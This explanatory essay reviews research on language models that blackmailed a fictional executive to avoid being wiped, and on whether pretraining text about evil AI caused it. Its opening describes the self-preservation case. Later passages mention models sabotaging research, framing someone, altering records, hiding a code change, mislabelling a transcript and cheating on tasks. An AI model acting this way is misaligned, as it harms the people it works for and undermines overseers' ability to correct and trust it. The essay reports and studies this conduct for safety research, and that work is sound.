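In a test by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, a model manages the email of a fictional company and has instructions to serve American interests. The emails show that an executive named Kyle is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. The researchers ran this and similar scenarios on 16 models from several companies. Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's most capable model, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose the affair in up to 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid being wiped, and nobody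 outside the test was involved.

In May 2026 Anthropic published a technical explanation of the blackmail, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), and a shorter version for the public, *Teaching Claude why*. Both attribute the behavior mainly to pretraining and say that post-training failed to correct it. Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, with no tasks in which the model used tools. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that in the unfamiliar test, the model treated its instructions as the opening of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do.

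Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes a stronger version of the claim, that the behaviour came primarily from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation." The technical post says only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations about AI from science fiction.

Anthropic's researchers did measure several things that fit this explanation.

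- Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a test about sabotaging research when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Its safety training seems to have been tied partly to the name.
- A small-scale version of the usual post-training made a smaller model only slightly less likely to misbehave, and the improvement soon stopped.
- Extra training on invented stories about well-behaved AIs made misbehaviour less common, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

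These results are good evidence that pretraining matters and that the safety training had a gap, but they don't show that the behaviour came from science fiction. To test that, Anthropic would have had to retrain the model from the start without science fiction and compare the two versions. The model could have learned the same behaviour from thrillers about human blackmailers, news reports, or researchers' essays about AIs that resist shutdown. The success of the hopeful stories doesn't show that science fiction was the cause either, because they could have worked even if the behaviour came from something else.

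The 2025 study also found that Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail 55% of the time when it wrote that it believed the situation was real, compared with about 7% when it wrote that it was probably in a test. A model that was only acting out a story might have been expected to do the opposite. But a character in a thriller also believes that the events are real, so the model may still have been acting out a story. The Next Web (2026) points out that the harm is the same whether or not the AI is only playing a part.

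### What reduced the blackmail

In Anthropic's experiments, the content of the training seemed to matter much more than the amount. The table gives the main results. A token is a fragment of text, on average about three quarters of an English word.

| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaviour before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of the AI refusing to misbehave in similar scenarios | 30 million tokens | 22% | 15% |
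| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | About 30 million tokens | 22% | 3% |
| More examples of the same kind | 85 million tokens | 22% | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma themselves | 3 million tokens | 22% | About 1% |
| Documents about Claude's principles, with stories about good AIs | A large set | 65% | 19% |

The first four rows are averages over three tests of Claude Sonnet 4, for blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The last row covers only blackmail and starts from a different model, so its figures aren't comparable with the rest.

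The advice to users was by far the most efficient. It needed about one twenty-eighth as much text as the scenarios that resembled the test, and it contained no story about an AI in danger. Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents about Claude's principles reduced misbehaviour further, by a factor of 1.3 to 3. In many of these stories, the character sets boundaries or stays calm in an ordinary difficult conversation. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether this subject matter was important or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

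Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has blackmailed anyone in this test. The result is less impressive for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5. Training a model not to blackmail evidently doesn't make it trustworthy in every situation. A follow-up on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes new simulations in which models altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript.

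### Controlled evidence

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch and varied only the training text about AI, a controlled comparison that the blackmail tests lacked. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a leading model, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens.

The researchers trained one version on ordinary web text. For another, they removed nearly all discussion of AI, including text about fictional villains such as HAL 9000. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, which described AIs behaving either badly or well. All four versions then answered thousands of questions in which an AI must choose between an acceptable action and a harmful but useful one. One question came from the passage in *AI 2027* where Agent-4 designs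 its successor.

| What the model read about AI | Harmful choices, topics covered by the artificial documents | Harmful choices, other topics | First set of questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Almost nothing | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Ordinary text plus bad AIs | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Ordinary text plus good AIs | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Removing ordinary writing about AI from the models' training data reduced their harmful choices from 45% to 31%. Adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones. Adding them helped even on topics that none of the artificial documents covered, so the models hadn't simply memorised the answers.

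After post-training, the model trained on additional documents about bad AIs made fewer harmful choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that represents it more clearly. The same kind of documents had the opposite effect when they were added only near the end of pretraining. After post-training, those models made harmful choices 42% or 43% of the time, more often than the ordinary model.

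The experiment doesn't show how much of the harm comes from fiction, because the filter removed novels, news and safety research together. Tice and colleagues also tried to improve a model with fiction alone. They rewrote thousands of old books to include a friendly AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast artificial companion, but these did much less good than plain documents about how an AI behaves in a crisis. Most of a novel is scenery, plot and other characters. If this dilutes the influence of good AIs in fiction, it probably dilutes the influence of bad ones too.

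A reader of the LessWrong post about *Alignment Pretraining* asked whether the effect came from the content of the documents or from their place early in training. The paper's results suggest it came from the content. A model trained on the good examples only in the last 1% of pretraining made harmful choices 9% of the time after post-training, the same rate as a model trained on them throughout.

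Choosing between two written answers is also very different from managing a company's email. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the same documents about good and bad AIs on a larger model, about the size of its o4-mini, and then trained it to reason through problems in mathematics and code. The version that had read about good AIs still did better on the multiple-choice questions, but by a smaller margin. In realistic chats and tasks with tools, the difference between the versions mostly disappeared, and in one chat test the version that had read about bad AIs behaved better. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, so the experiment doesn't show how the documents and safety training would work together.

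Other researchers have found that such documents can guide later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different descriptions of how they should behave, then gave both the same safety training. The models ended up with different values. But a small amount of conflicting training can weaken this influence. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a fictional shipping dispatcher who follows a charter of fair rules, then on 8,192 decisions in which the choice that followed the charter was also the most profitable. When the charter and profit later conflicted, a model of about 110 billion parameters followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the training decisions with ones that favoured profit reduced this to 13%, though the model still praised the charter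 in conversation.

These experiments suggest that what a model reads about AI matters most where its later training is sparse or ambiguous. This agrees with Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail, that safety training had hardly covered tasks involving tools. It also means that a few badly chosen examples late in training could undo the effect of many good stories.

### Stories without any AI in them

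A model can pick up habits from human characters as well. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person helps another with an everyday problem. In 100 of the stories, the helper responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. The trained model gave subtly harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users, up from 0.3% before the training, and never gave it to polite users.

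Characters who resembled the model influenced it more. In one experiment, polite helpers talked about bees when someone told them not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. Afterwards the model was more likely to bring up bees. If ordinary fiction works in the same way, the courteous HAL 9000 should be a worse influence than AM, the computer that tortures people in Ellison's story. Removing every story about an evil computer would also leave in the training data stories about charming human traitors, which could influence the model too. But the researchers trained the model on these stories in a short, concentrated run at the end of its training, so the effect of a few thousand novels scattered through pretraining could be far weaker.

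### Whether writers should stop

Some readers told the *AI 2027* team that it shouldn't publish a story about a treacherous AI, in case future models learned from it. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* replies that post-training shapes a model's behaviour far more than pretraining does. Claude, for example, behaves much more like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be than like the Terminator. The team also cites a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic trained models on documents claiming that Claude cheats on its tasks. The models did cheat more, but the team says even simple further training removed most of the effect. Anthropic's own summary, however, says such changes can often persist.

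One commenter thought the reply was too dismissive, arguing that a model may fall back on imitating characters in the text it was first trained on when its later training hasn't covered a situation. Kutasov and colleagues later gave much the same explanation for the blackmail.

The team's argument about scale is stronger. A 100,000-word novel is about 130,000 tokens, or roughly one four-millionth of the text that Tice and colleagues used for the main stage of pretraining. At that stage they added artificial documents equal in length to about 38,000 such novels. No single writer could have that much influence, although a whole genre with its reviews and summaries might. AI Futures Project adds that if such stories turn out to be harmful, companies can filter them out of the training data, which is much easier than persuading everyone to stop writing them.

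Adding good stories may also have a drawback. *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, a critical post, suggests that a capable model might recognise the artificial stories as fabrications and come to distrust the people who wrote them. The author concedes that the evidence for this is weak. A model would have to notice the deception while reading, or remember particular documents well enough to judge them later. It would also have to distinguish them from all the other artificial text that developers use. Companies could avoid part of the problem by making the stories clearly fictional, as Kutasov and colleagues did.
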